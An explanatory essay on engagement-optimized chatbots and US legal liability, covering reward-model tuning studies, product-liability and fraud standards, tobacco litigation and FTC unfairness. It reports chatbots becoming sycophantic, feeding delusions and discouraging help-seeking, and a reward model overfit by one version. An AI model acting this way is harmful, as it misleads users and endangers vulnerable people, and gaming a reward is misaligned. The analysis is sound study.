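# When optimizing a chatbot for engagement becomes unlawful exploitation

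## How chatbots are tuned for engagement, and what the law asks a company to have known

Engagement optimization means training or tuning a product to raise measures of its use, such as session length, return visits or user approval. Social media companies have long done this with feeds and notifications. Chatbot companies now do it with conversation. They record which replies users like and which bring them back, then train the next version to produce more replies like those. Some users, and the families of some users who died, have sued in American courts, alleging that this caused dependence, delusion or suicide. Those cases depend heavily on what the company knew, or could have found out, about the danger when it released the product.

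Suppose two companies release the same update to the same kind of chatbot. The update makes the chatbot warmer and more agreeable, and people use it more. In a small number of users who are already unwell, it also feeds delusions and discourages them from seeking help. At one company, nobody has noticed the harm. Its engineers compared the new version with the old for a week, saw use go up and released it. At the other, safety staff saw the pattern in test conversations and sent a memo to the head of product, who read it and released the update anyway. The injuries are identical, but whether the law treats the companies alike depends on which claim the injured people bring, because the memo matters for some claims and not for others.

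### How engagement gets into a chatbot

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, becomes fluent through initial training on vast amounts of text. The company can tune it for engagement later, when it adjusts the model to produce some kinds of reply more often than others. This is usually done with a reward model, a second program that scores each reply by how well people are likely to receive it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version for social chatbots on the Chai platform. The researchers trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behavior, and used it to discard low-scoring candidate replies before the user saw them. In trials on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversation length rose by up to 70%, which for one model meant a rise of more than 30%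 in user retention.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more elaborate process at Meta. Starting in January 2024, the company developed 15 versions of the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each round started from logged conversations. Trained annotators compared two possible replies at a point in a chat and picked the more engaging one, and the team used their choices to train a reward model, which scores replies. In its simplest form, the training minimizes the penalty −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where *r*₁ is the score of the reply the annotator picked, *r*₂ is the score of the other reply, and σ is a function that turns the gap between them into a probability. The penalty is small when the picked reply scores much higher, so over many comparisons the scores come to reflect the annotators' judgments of what is engaging.

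Other models predicted what users would do next, such as writing again within ten minutes or leaving a thumbs-up or a heart. The team found the predictions for continuing the conversation and for the thumbs-up reliable enough to help select training examples, though the annotators' preferences remained the main reward. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring replies.

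Meta tested each version in a seven-day A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. It measured how often users returned by engagement breadth, the share of periods in the week in which a user engaged at all, averaged over everyone in the group. It measured how heavily they used the chatbot by engagement depth, the average total engagement among those who engaged at least once. Of eight versions released after the public launch, seven beat the version before them, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

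Version 12 was the exception. It scored unusually well with the reward model that the team had trained on user traffic, winning 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor, but depth among real users fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had also begun to overuse emojis. Nie and colleagues caught both problems because they were measuring depth and emoji use. They corrected the data and capped the reward model's win rate at 65%. Their main response metrics cover length, formatting, emojis, tone, needless refusals and obedience to the character's instructions, none of which would detect a user becoming dependent. Every version also had to pass Meta's separate safety checks before release, including automatic classifiers and a review by testers who try to provoke bad behavior. But a team can notice only the side effects it measures, and a week of testing can reveal only those that appear within that week.

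Product features can also increase engagement. A persona gives the user a particular character to return to, and Meta trained its chatbots to stay in character. Over seven versions, the share of replies that departed from a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Memory features carry facts from earlier conversations into later ones, so returning users don't have to reintroduce themselves. Some features prolong the chat directly. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes much of a 2.1% gain in breadth to images that the chatbot offered without being asked, and *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, lists a button that suggests follow-up questions as an engagement mechanism.

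### Aim and by-product

Meta's character team said openly that its models were "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Other companies, and other teams at Meta, have had similar aims. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general assistant on "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to replies. They wanted a proxy for satisfaction, and they chose the heart partly because it was linked with retention. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. This correlation doesn't show whether pleasing replies kept people or whether people already inclined to stay gave more hearts.

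The team then trained three versions, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety constant and setting the weight on hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. Helpfulness scores dropped by 4% and 16% respectively, and safety scores also slipped. The tone grew more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues also reported that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them.

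Yet both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and they said goodbye more often, because people tend to leave a heart when a conversation is ending. Approval and session length are different targets, and training on one can work against the other. A chatbot's flattery doesn't show that its maker set out to keep people talking. A company may collect ratings only to improve its answers and still get sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests, because people rate agreement highly. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after a failure of this general kind.

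Courts can usually establish easily that a company aimed for engagement, because companies publish that aim. But wanting people to come back, as newspapers and game studios also do, doesn't show that a company knew of any harm. The defense that engagement was only a by-product is also weak, because a company that learns of a harmful by-product and keeps it has the same knowledge as one that designed it in. The aim matters more as a motive, since it can explain why someone who had read a warning set it aside.

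### What "exploitation" means in a complaint

Exploitation is mostly not a legal term. The European Union's AI Act forbids certain systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but an American plaintiff has to fit the accusation into existing claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence, fraud, or unfair or deceptive practices. The federal test for an unfair practice is based on consumer injury and does not include knowledge as an element. In November 2025, the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in Los Angeles, making nearly all of these claims. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the complaint has nine causes of action, including defective design, negligence, unfair competition and failure to warn of dangers of psychological dependency that were allegedly "known or knowable" when GPT-4o came out.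 The firm called the theories untested.

These claims require different states of mind, and some require none. California's rules matter most for chatbots because so many of the cases are there. In *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, the attorney Rinkerman (2026) counts seven suicide-related suits filed against OpenAI in California state courts in 2025.

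### Design defects: no knowledge required

Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product whether or not it was careless. The California Supreme Court set out two tests for a defective design in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), and the majority restated them in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and the manufacturer bears the burden of justifying the design.

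A plaintiff who relies on consumer expectations must show causation and, as the appeals court explained in *Vermeulen v. Superior Court* (1988), produce evidence that the product fell short of what ordinary consumers expect. The plaintiff does not have to prove what the manufacturer knew. Justice Broussard, concurring in *Anderson*, wrote that such a plaintiff recovers whether or not the manufacturer could have known of the problem, and gave the example of a woman who developed toxic shock syndrome from a tampon. The majority left that point undecided. Risk-benefit cases are slightly different because courts in effect treat the manufacturer as having current scientific knowledge of the risk, whatever its own people knew.

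A company that was unaware and one that was warned are in the same position here. Their best defense is the threshold argument that a chatbot is not a "product." Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service, although a federal judge in Florida has let design claims against the Character.AI app proceed.

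### Known or knowable

The rule that holds a manufacturer to the best scientific knowledge available at the time owes much to asbestos litigation. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld a jury's verdict against the manufacturers for failing to warn him. The manufacturers had argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger until about 1968, but the court noted that the disease was well established in the medical literature by the mid-1930s. It held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert, keep up with research, and test its own product with an effort in proportion to the danger. None of the defendants had ever tested how its product affected insulation workers, so they could not use their ignorance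 as a defense.

One study favored the asbestos industry. Researchers who examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards in 1945 found only three cases of asbestosis and described the work as relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease generally takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. A seven-day A/B test would likewise miss any harm that builds up over months of conversation, and a company that had run no other tests would probably struggle to argue that it could not have known about such a harm.

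A harm's rarity also doesn't excuse a company from warning about it. The judges in *Borel* relied on an earlier case about a polio vaccine that gave the disease to roughly one recipient in a million. The maker still had a duty to warn, because the harm was grave and the person taking the risk had the right to decide whether to take it. The most popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so a harm that affects one user in a million would affect hundreds of people.

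California's version of the rule comes from *Anderson*. Carl Anderson, an electrician in a naval shipyard, sued asbestos manufacturers, and the court held on appeal that the manufacturers could tell a jury what science had and had not established when they sold their products. A plaintiff must prove that the manufacturer did not adequately warn of a danger it knew about or could have known about from the best "generally recognized and prevailing" science and medicine of the day. The majority reasoned that nobody can warn of an unknowable danger, and that without this limit every manufacturer would become the insurer of its customers. The California Supreme Court later applied the rule to prescription drugs.

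Chatbot companies can argue that a risk was not yet part of "generally recognized and prevailing" knowledge, because research on dependence and delusion among chatbot users is young and a single alarming paper does not meet that standard. Each new study weakens this argument, including the companies' own. After Han and colleagues published, for example, companies could have known that training a chatbot on approval can make it less safe. A company that had been warned of a risk cannot make this argument, because the rule covers risks a maker actually knew of as well as those it could have discovered.

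### Negligence, and the duty that continues after release

Negligence depends on what a reasonably prudent company would have known and done. The California Supreme Court distinguished this from the known-or-knowable standard in *Anderson*, although the judges in *Borel* had called the two essentially similar. In the California court's example, a manufacturer's own tests show no danger while other scientists report one, and the manufacturer reasonably decides not to warn users. It may escape a negligence claim, but it is strictly liable because the scientific community knew of the danger and the user was entitled to be told. Justice Mosk, dissenting in part, thought this often "a distinction without a substantial difference", because both claims fail unless the manufacturer knew or should have known of the danger.

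A company that was unaware of harm has a defense to a negligence claim if it looked for harm with competent methods and found none. If it never looked, it has to explain why a reasonable company in its position would not have looked either. A company whose safety staff warned it of harm is in a weaker position, but it may still have a defense. A large safety staff will write many memos, some of them mistaken, and the head of product may have had stronger evidence against the warning.

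Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, requires a seller to warn users after the sale if a reasonable person in its place would do so. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the users and assume they are unaware, whether a warning can reach them and be of use, and whether the risk justifies the burden. A lawn mower's maker may not know who owns it ten years later, but a chatbot company has its users' accounts and can message them the same day or withdraw the update. A company that was unaware of the risk at release therefore loses that defense, and has a duty to warn, once complaints or outside research should have alerted it.

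### Actual knowledge, conscious disregard and deceit

Some claims, such as aiding and abetting, require proof of what people in the company actually knew. In the suit over Character.AI, as Rinkerman recounts, the judge let such a claim against Google go forward because the plaintiff alleged that internal Google reports had described defects in the underlying model and that several employees had studied the dangers. Those allegations went beyond ignored red flags and, if true, could support an inference of actual knowledge. Plaintiffs usually prove knowledge through documents and testimony, which is sometimes very old. In the Northern District of California's *In Re Related Asbestos Cases* (1982), the plaintiff offered depositions from a doctor who had died five years before, and the court considered them relevant to whether and when the manufacturer Johns-Manville had notice of the hazard.

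A plaintiff can recover compensation by proving that the company knew of the danger, but punitive damages, which punish the defendant beyond the cost of the injury, require more. Under California *Civil Code section 3294*, the plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the "more likely than not" standard in ordinary civil claims. A plaintiff suing a chatbot company doesn't need to allege that it intended to injure anyone, because malice also includes "despicable conduct" carried on with a willful and conscious disregard of others' safety. Conscious disregard means that the company was aware of a probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it, so proving that it should have noticed the danger is not enough.

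When the defendant is a corporation, the statute also requires that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or ratified the wrong, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others. The California Supreme Court defined "managing agent" in *White v. Ultramar, Inc* (1999), in which a zone manager had fired a convenience store worker after the worker testified at a colleague's unemployment hearing. The court held that the power to hire and fire is not enough. A managing agent must exercise substantial independent authority, so that the person's decisions "ultimately determine corporate policy". The zone manager met that test, and the $300,000 in punitive damages stood. The court noted that the provision's drafters had meant to spare employers who were merely negligent or reckless.

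An employee's job title does little to determine whether they are a managing agent. A ruling of the Santa Barbara Superior Court cites a case in which a human resources generalist at a bank counted as one. Proof that an employee is a managing agent must also be clear and convincing, according to an appeals decision quoted in the notes to California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*.

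It matters who received the memo. If it had stopped with a mid-level engineer, the company would have had knowledge in some sense, but perhaps not through anyone whose disregard the law attributes to it. A head of product who decides what hundreds of millions of people will use is much more likely to count as a managing agent. The plaintiff would still have to show that the memo described a probable danger and not a remote one. The unaware company is safest if its ignorance is honest. Rinkerman lists situations in which courts have awarded punitive damages in product cases, including when a defendant knew of an increased risk and failed to conduct adequate safety studies. A company that suspects a harm and decides not to investigate no longer fits the example of the unaware company.

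Intent to deceive is the most demanding standard. Section 3294 defines fraud as intentionally misrepresenting or concealing a material fact known to the defendant, with the intention of depriving someone of property or legal rights or otherwise causing injury. The warned company does not commit fraud just by shipping the update. It comes close to fraud if it then tells the public that testing found no such problem, but the plaintiff must still prove that it lied with the intention of causing one of those harms.

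| Standard | What the plaintiff must prove about knowledge | Unaware company | Warned company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Nothing about the company's own knowledge | Liable if the design is defective | Liable on the same terms |
| Known or knowable | The company knew of the risk, or the best science of the time could have revealed it | Liable if the science was there to find | Liable if it gave no adequate warning |
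| Negligence | A reasonable company would have known and acted | Liable if it should have tested and did not | Probably liable, unless it had good reason to discount the memo |
| Duty to warn after sale | The company knew or should have known after release | Liable once complaints or research should have alerted it | Duty applies from the first day |
| Actual knowledge | People in the company in fact knew | Not met | Met, if the memo was clear |
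| Conscious disregard | A managing agent or someone more senior knew of a probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it | Not met, unless it suspected harm and chose not to look | Possible, on clear and convincing proof |
| Intent to deceive | The company knowingly misstated or hid a material fact in order to injure or to deprive someone of rights | Not met | Not met by the release alone |

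### Causation

Each injury claim also requires proof that the product contributed to the harm. In California negligence cases, the test from *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) is whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in causing the harm, even if it was not the only one. In one of the insulation workers' cases, Borel had handled several companies' products over 33 years and nobody could say which dust had made him ill, but the jury was still entitled to find against each company. Causation is harder to prove for suicide and psychosis, because they have many causes and the user was often unwell before the first conversation. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims against OpenAI to depend on causation, case by case.

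A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must also show that a warning would have changed something. Borel had testified that if he had known how dangerous the dust was, "I would have gotten out of it." In the Character.AI case, the mother of a 14-year-old alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she been warned, and at that early stage the allegation was enough. An adult who was already deep in a delusion when the warning appeared is a less convincing witness on this point. A plaintiff can prove that the head of product read the memo and that the company shipped the update anyway, and still lose if the jury believes the illness would have taken the same course without the chatbot.

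## Tobacco: how internal research became proof of knowledge

From the 1950s into the 1990s, smokers and their families sued American cigarette companies and collected nothing. For most of that time, company scientists accepted that smoking caused lung cancer, but plaintiffs could not prove that they did while the internal documents stayed in company files and law offices. In the 1990s, judges ordered the companies to hand over millions of pages, and the companies agreed to pay billions of dollars.

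### The Frank Statement and the files behind it

The first suits followed studies in the early 1950s that linked smoking with cancer. The presidents of five cigarette companies met in 1953 to plan a response and hired a public relations firm, according to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (*United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, 2009). On January 4, 1954, the industry published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. The companies called their customers' health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business". They said they believed cigarettes were not injurious, and promised to fund research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity". The committee they set up for this later became the Council for Tobacco Research.

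The promise increased the companies' legal risk. A seller that keeps quiet about a danger risks a claim for failure to warn, but one that promises to investigate and then misstates its findings also risks a claim for fraud. For more than forty years, the companies publicly maintained that the link between smoking and disease was an open question.

Juries at first gave tobacco companies the benefit of the doubt. In *Lartigue v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.*, tried in 1960, the defendants disputed that smoking had caused the plaintiff's cancer, and won. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict in 1963, writing that a manufacturer is not an insurer "against the unknowable". In 1973, the same court held asbestos makers to the knowledge of an expert.

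Reynolds already had contrary evidence in its files. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes a 1953 survey in which Claude Teague, a Reynolds scientist, concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British scientists toured the American industry and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton represented Minnesota against the industry, so their view that such papers would "surely" have changed the *Lartigue* verdict comes from advocates. But a federal judge later heard the companies' side at length and made similar findings about what they knew.

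The memos on nicotine were blunter. Sir Charles Ellis, a senior scientist at British American Tobacco, wrote in 1961 that "smokers are nicotine addicts". In 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of its American affiliate Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". At Philip Morris in 1969, the researcher William Dunn acknowledged that cigarette smoke was a drug, but warned that saying so outside the company had "dangerous F.D.A. implications", meaning that the Food and Drug Administration might try to regulate cigarettes.

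The industry's lawyers understood that plaintiffs could use such papers against it. In 1970, David Hardy, an outside lawyer, told Brown & Williamson that evidence of actual knowledge would substantially prove a claim for compensation, and that a jury could also treat that knowledge as the willfulness or recklessness that supports punitive damages.

### Cipollone: a duty breached and nothing paid

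By the 1980s the companies had changed their defense. Cigarette packs had carried a federal warning since 1966, so the companies argued that everybody knew the risks and that smokers had freely chosen to take them. Addiction was the weak point in this argument. In 1980 a Tobacco Institute employee passed on a written warning from the industry's lawyers that the industry could not defend smoking as free choice if the smoker was addicted.

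The family of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who had died of lung cancer, tested the new defense in New Jersey. The judge ordered the companies to release thousands of pages of confidential documents, the first ruling of its kind against the industry. In 1988, the jury found that Liggett had breached its duty to warn before 1966 and that this breach was a cause of Cipollone's smoking and death, according to the *Tulane Law Review* note *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*. It rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims. Because the jury assigned 80% of the responsibility to Cipollone, her estate received nothing on the warning claim. Her husband won $400,000 because Liggett had broken express promises about its product, but an appeals court overturned that award and the company never paid it.

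The case then went to the U.S. Supreme Court on a different question, whether the federal label protected the companies from warning claims under state law. Justice Stevens's controlling opinion in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) turned to a 1969 statute that barred states from imposing their own smoking-and-health requirements on cigarette advertising. Plaintiffs could no longer argue that advertisements after the statute took effect should have carried more or clearer warnings. They could still bring claims about earlier warnings, and claims about later conduct if these were based on a company's testing and research, express promises, false statements of fact or conspiracy. Most of the surviving claims depended on what the companies had done and known in private.

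Few plaintiffs could afford a long lawsuit against a tobacco company. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted in 1988 that the company won by making its opponents spend all of their money. In 1993, after ten years of tobacco litigation, the Cipollone family's law firm asked to withdraw from the remaining cases.

### Discovery and the secrecy of lawyers

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Lawyers request categories of documents in writing and question witnesses in sessions called depositions. A party can object that a request is too broad or too costly, and a judge settles the dispute. Each side must also preserve its records. In 2004 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, fined Philip Morris and its parent company $2.75 million for destroying e-mail over at least two years despite a court order to preserve records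 (Corr, 2004, *Judge Fines Philip Morris $2.75 Million for E-Mail Destruction*).

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation. The company briefly describes each withheld item in a privilege log so that the other side can challenge the claim. Neither rule covers the underlying facts, so a scientist can't make a laboratory result secret by copying the report to a lawyer.

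Under the crime-fraud exception, a client loses this protection for advice it used to further a crime or fraud. The exception applies to planned or ongoing wrongdoing, so a client who asks how to defend itself over a past fraud can keep the advice secret. As Ciresi and colleagues explain, the party seeking the documents must first offer enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that they may contain evidence of a fraud. The judge may then read some of them in private. The judge then decides whether there is a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence if nobody rebuts it, that the communications furthered the fraud and were closely related to it. The company can respond before the documents go to the other side. The ruling settles only who may read the documents, and the plaintiff must still prove the fraud at trial.

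### Research routed through lawyers

The Council for Tobacco Research awarded most ordinary grants through a board of scientists, but cigarette companies chose its "Special Projects" on their lawyers' advice. In *Sackman v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (E.D.N.Y. 1996), Liggett itself explained that these projects funded research the companies expected to help them in lawsuits or before Congress. A proposal that the council's scientific director disliked could still become a "lawyers' special project", and the industry claimed legal privilege to withhold the results.

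Companies treated their own science similarly. In 1955 Alan Rodgman, a Reynolds scientist, wrote a report called "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies". Four decades later the company listed it in a privilege log as a report prepared at the legal department's request, concerning "a smoking and health issue". Reynolds also claimed privilege over more than 2,500 reports by another scientist, Frank Colby, who testified that the smoking-and-health analysis was "channeled through the lawyers".

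Philip Morris went further and closed the laboratory where Victor DeNoble had studied nicotine and related compounds in the early 1980s. Dunn had written in 1980 that nicotine was the subject "where our attorneys least want us to be", partly because the companies' defense in court was that they knew of no link between smoking and disease. In the spring of 1984 the company dismissed DeNoble and ended the program. That July an outside lawyer sent Philip Morris a review of DeNoble's papers. The review concluded that doing and publishing such research was "ill-advised from a litigation point of view".

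Ciresi and colleagues quote a later internal document that attributes the closure to the lawyers' unfavorable review. That explanation is uncertain because the July letter came after the dismissal and, according to the same document, no record of the company's reasons had been found. Dunn's memo makes it plausible that the lawyers had given the same advice earlier, but the evidence of motive is circumstantial.

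### Haines and Minnesota

Plaintiffs first made serious use of the crime-fraud exception in a suit by the family of another dead smoker. In *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), Judge Sarokin found a prima facie case of fraud and ordered the industry to produce research council documents. He wrote that the tobacco industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation". The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit vacated the order on procedural grounds in an opinion by Judge Aldisert (1992), also titled *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc*, and removed Sarokin from the case because his strong language created an appearance of bias. The plaintiffs had shown that the crime-fraud argument could work, but they still did not have the documents.

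Minnesota had more money and a different kind of claim. In 1994 the state and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry, partly to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. The plaintiffs refused the companies' offer of documents already produced elsewhere. Brown & Williamson had handed over 1,350 pages in all its litigation before 1994, but it produced more than four million in Minnesota. Together the defendants produced about 35 million pages, though they withheld more than 230,000 documents as privileged.

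In May 1997 Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick found a prima facie case that the companies had used lawyers to hide research on safety. He cautioned in the ruling that he had not concluded that anyone had committed a crime or fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents*. Fitzpatrick calculated that a lawyer would need more than six years to read all the disputed documents, so a court-appointed official, Mark Gehan, examined samples and ruled on whole categories. Liggett had by then settled with the state and given up its own claims of privilege. After hearings on Liggett's papers, Gehan concluded in *Report of Special Master* that lawyers' control of the industry's research fell within the crime-fraud exception. In February 1998, during the trial, he recommended releasing about 39,000 more documents.

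Philip Morris's lawyer Greg Little objected that the memos contained lawyers' views of the strengths and weaknesses of the case (Stawicki, 1998, *Minnesota Supreme Court blocks release of tobacco documents*). That is normally a good reason to keep documents secret. Imwinkelried and McCall objected in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc* that the ruling neglected the public interest in product safety research. The companies won a brief stay, but on April 6 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to extend it. A judge has since applied the same exception to Meta.

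The companies settled on May 8, 1998, just before the case went to the jury. The state was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. The industry also settled with all the other states, 46 of them in a joint agreement. The documents probably did much to bring about these settlements, but the plaintiffs had changed too. A state suing over its own medical bills didn't have to defend one smoker's decision to keep smoking, which had defeated the Cipollone family's claim, and it could outlast a defense meant to exhaust its opponents.

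### Findings on addiction and nicotine

The federal government brought its own case in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law that prohibits running an enterprise through a pattern of crimes such as mail and wire fraud. Judge Kessler heard nine months of evidence without a jury, including almost 14,000 exhibits and live testimony from 84 witnesses. In August 2006 she found that the companies had conspired for decades to defraud smokers.

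Kessler found that the companies had recognized nicotine as an addictive drug decades before the scientific community did, and had publicly denied it. She also found that they designed cigarettes to deliver enough nicotine to create and sustain addiction, and denied that too. One well-documented method was adding ammonia, which makes cigarette smoke less acidic and so increases the share of "free" nicotine, the form that smokers absorb fastest. In a 1973 study, Reynolds scientists measured the acidity of rival brands' smoke and suggested that Marlboro's would give smokers a quicker nicotine "kick".

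On appeal, the companies argued that "addiction" was ambiguous and that they had kept to an older, narrower definition. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in 2009 because Kessler had found that they deliberately campaigned to mislead people about how hard it is to quit. Philip Morris's chief executive had testified in 1997 that cigarettes, if habit-forming at all, were "much more like" Gummi Bears. The judges upheld most of the ruling but dismissed the two trade organizations from the case.

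The government won only part of its case. Kessler found no proof that the companies had deliberately held back safer designs, and an appeals court had already ruled that they could not be forced to give up their profits. Her orders mostly governed the companies' future conduct. For example, they had to publish corrective statements, stop using descriptions like "light", and give the public access to their litigation documents.

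### How a corporation comes to know something

Suppose a chemist at a cigarette company knows that nicotine is addictive, and a press officer who has never met the chemist writes that it isn't. If a court combines what all the employees know, the company has lied, even though neither employee has. In its *US Post Trial Brief* (2005), the U.S. Department of Justice argued that each company possessed the collective knowledge of its staff, and that a court could infer unlawful intent from the employees' collective knowledge and intent.

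The D.C. Circuit was "dubious" of the second step. Fraud requires intent to deceive, and the judges looked for that intent in the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved a false statement. They cited an earlier ruling that a company's knowledge of facts may be combined from what several people know, but that specific employees must have the wrongful intent. On that approach, the press officer's honest mistake is not fraud.

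The appeals judges did, however, allow a court to infer intent when a company's research repeatedly points to a conclusion, its employees repeatedly acknowledge that conclusion in internal memos, and a senior executive then tells the public the opposite. This did not require proof that the executive had seen the memos. Research on nicotine and disease was central to the cigarette business, and Kessler had thought it "absurd" to believe that the people running the companies knew nothing of it. The appeals judges added that reckless disregard for the truth was enough.

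For some executives, the evidence of knowledge was direct. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their babies, although the company's head of research had told him otherwise two years earlier.

A year after the tobacco ruling, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, threw out a verdict against a government contractor accused of making false claims for payment (*USA v. Science Applications Intl*, 2010). The trial judge had told the jury it could rely on the company's "collective knowledge", which conflicted with the state of mind the statute required.

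A chatbot company's knowledge could easily be divided in the same way. Its analysts might see that a few users talk to the product for most of the night, while its safety staff read conversations that reinforce delusions. Meanwhile, its chief executive might tell reporters that testing has found no sign of dependence. Under the tobacco ruling, a plaintiff alleging fraud would have to show that the executive knew this was false, or that the findings had circulated so widely that a person in that position must have known or been reckless. A single memo within one team would be weak evidence compared with decades of tobacco research. Dividing the knowledge helps the company much less against a failure-to-warn claim, because the known-or-knowable standard doesn't depend on what any one employee knew.

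A company also cannot defend a false statement by pointing out that scientists still disagree. The cigarette makers argued that there was no scientific consensus before 1986 on the dangers of secondhand smoke. The D.C. Circuit answered that what mattered was what the companies themselves knew, and their own research had revealed the hazard before then. If a chatbot company found harm in its own data and denied it, the company likewise could not defend the denial by pointing out that the research is still new.

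### How far the comparison reaches chatbots

The comparison between tobacco and chatbots is closest on product design. Tobacco scientists measured how changes to the product affected nicotine delivery, and chatbot companies measure how changes to the model affect return visits. But nicotine creates a physical dependence that a laboratory can study directly, while users may return to a chatbot only because they found it useful. Proof of higher engagement is therefore closer to proof of higher cigarette sales than to proof of addiction. However, evidence that a chatbot company knew of harm may be easier to find than it was for tobacco, because the company often holds records of users' conversations, where warning signs can appear long before anyone publishes a study.

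The tobacco comparison is weaker on concealment. The tobacco companies denied for four decades what their own scientists had accepted, while OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Chatbot developers have also published some of their awkward results, as Meta did with the models it trained on heart reactions, so a charge of tobacco-style secrecy is harder to sustain, at least for those results. A company that published its engagement gains but kept its findings on dependence private would be closer to the cigarette makers.

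Chatbots also do a great deal of good. They may help with work, study or loneliness, and most users don't allege any injury. Cigarettes, by contrast, kill when people use them as intended, and the surgeon general estimated in 1989 that at least a quarter of regular smokers die of diseases that smoking causes. A chatbot's benefits would count heavily under the risk-benefit test for a defective design. They matter less in a claim for failure to warn, as the polio vaccine case showed, and they don't excuse a false statement.

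Companies replace chatbot models every few months, so a test that found harmful flattery in one version may be weak evidence about the version that the injured person used. Plaintiffs will often need documents about that particular release. Cigarettes changed too, with filters, "light" brands and ammonia, but their main purpose was still to deliver nicotine, and a memo from 1963 remained good evidence thirty years later. Frequent replacement also weakens a company's excuse for leaving a known problem in place, because each new release is a chance to fix it.

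The sharpest difference from tobacco is that a chatbot produces words. The tobacco companies argued that the First Amendment protected their public statements and lost, because the Constitution doesn't protect fraud. The D.C. Circuit remarked that they would have had a better argument if the statements had been false but not deliberately so. That reasoning covers what a chatbot company tells the public about its research, but it doesn't settle whether the company can be held liable for the chatbot's replies. A plaintiff can therefore rely directly on the tobacco cases to allege that executives lied about test results, but will need other authority to allege that the replies themselves were too flattering.

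## Federal unfair-practices cases, from tractors to chatbots

Smokers' lawsuits failed for decades partly because plaintiffs could not prove what cigarette companies knew. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can rule against a company without proving that anyone there knew of the harm. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and a practice can be unfair or deceptive without bad intent. Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so an injured user cannot sue under it. To obtain penalties or refunds, however, the agency often has to show something about the company's knowledge.

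### The three-part test

The FTC listed its criteria for unfairness in 1964, in a rule on cigarette advertising. It considered whether a practice injured consumers, whether it offended public policy, and whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". These loose criteria gave the agency wide discretion. In 1978 it proposed limiting ads for sugary foods during children's television programs, and the Washington Post's editorial board scoffed that this would make the agency "a great national nanny". Congress then cut back the FTC's powers, as Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts.

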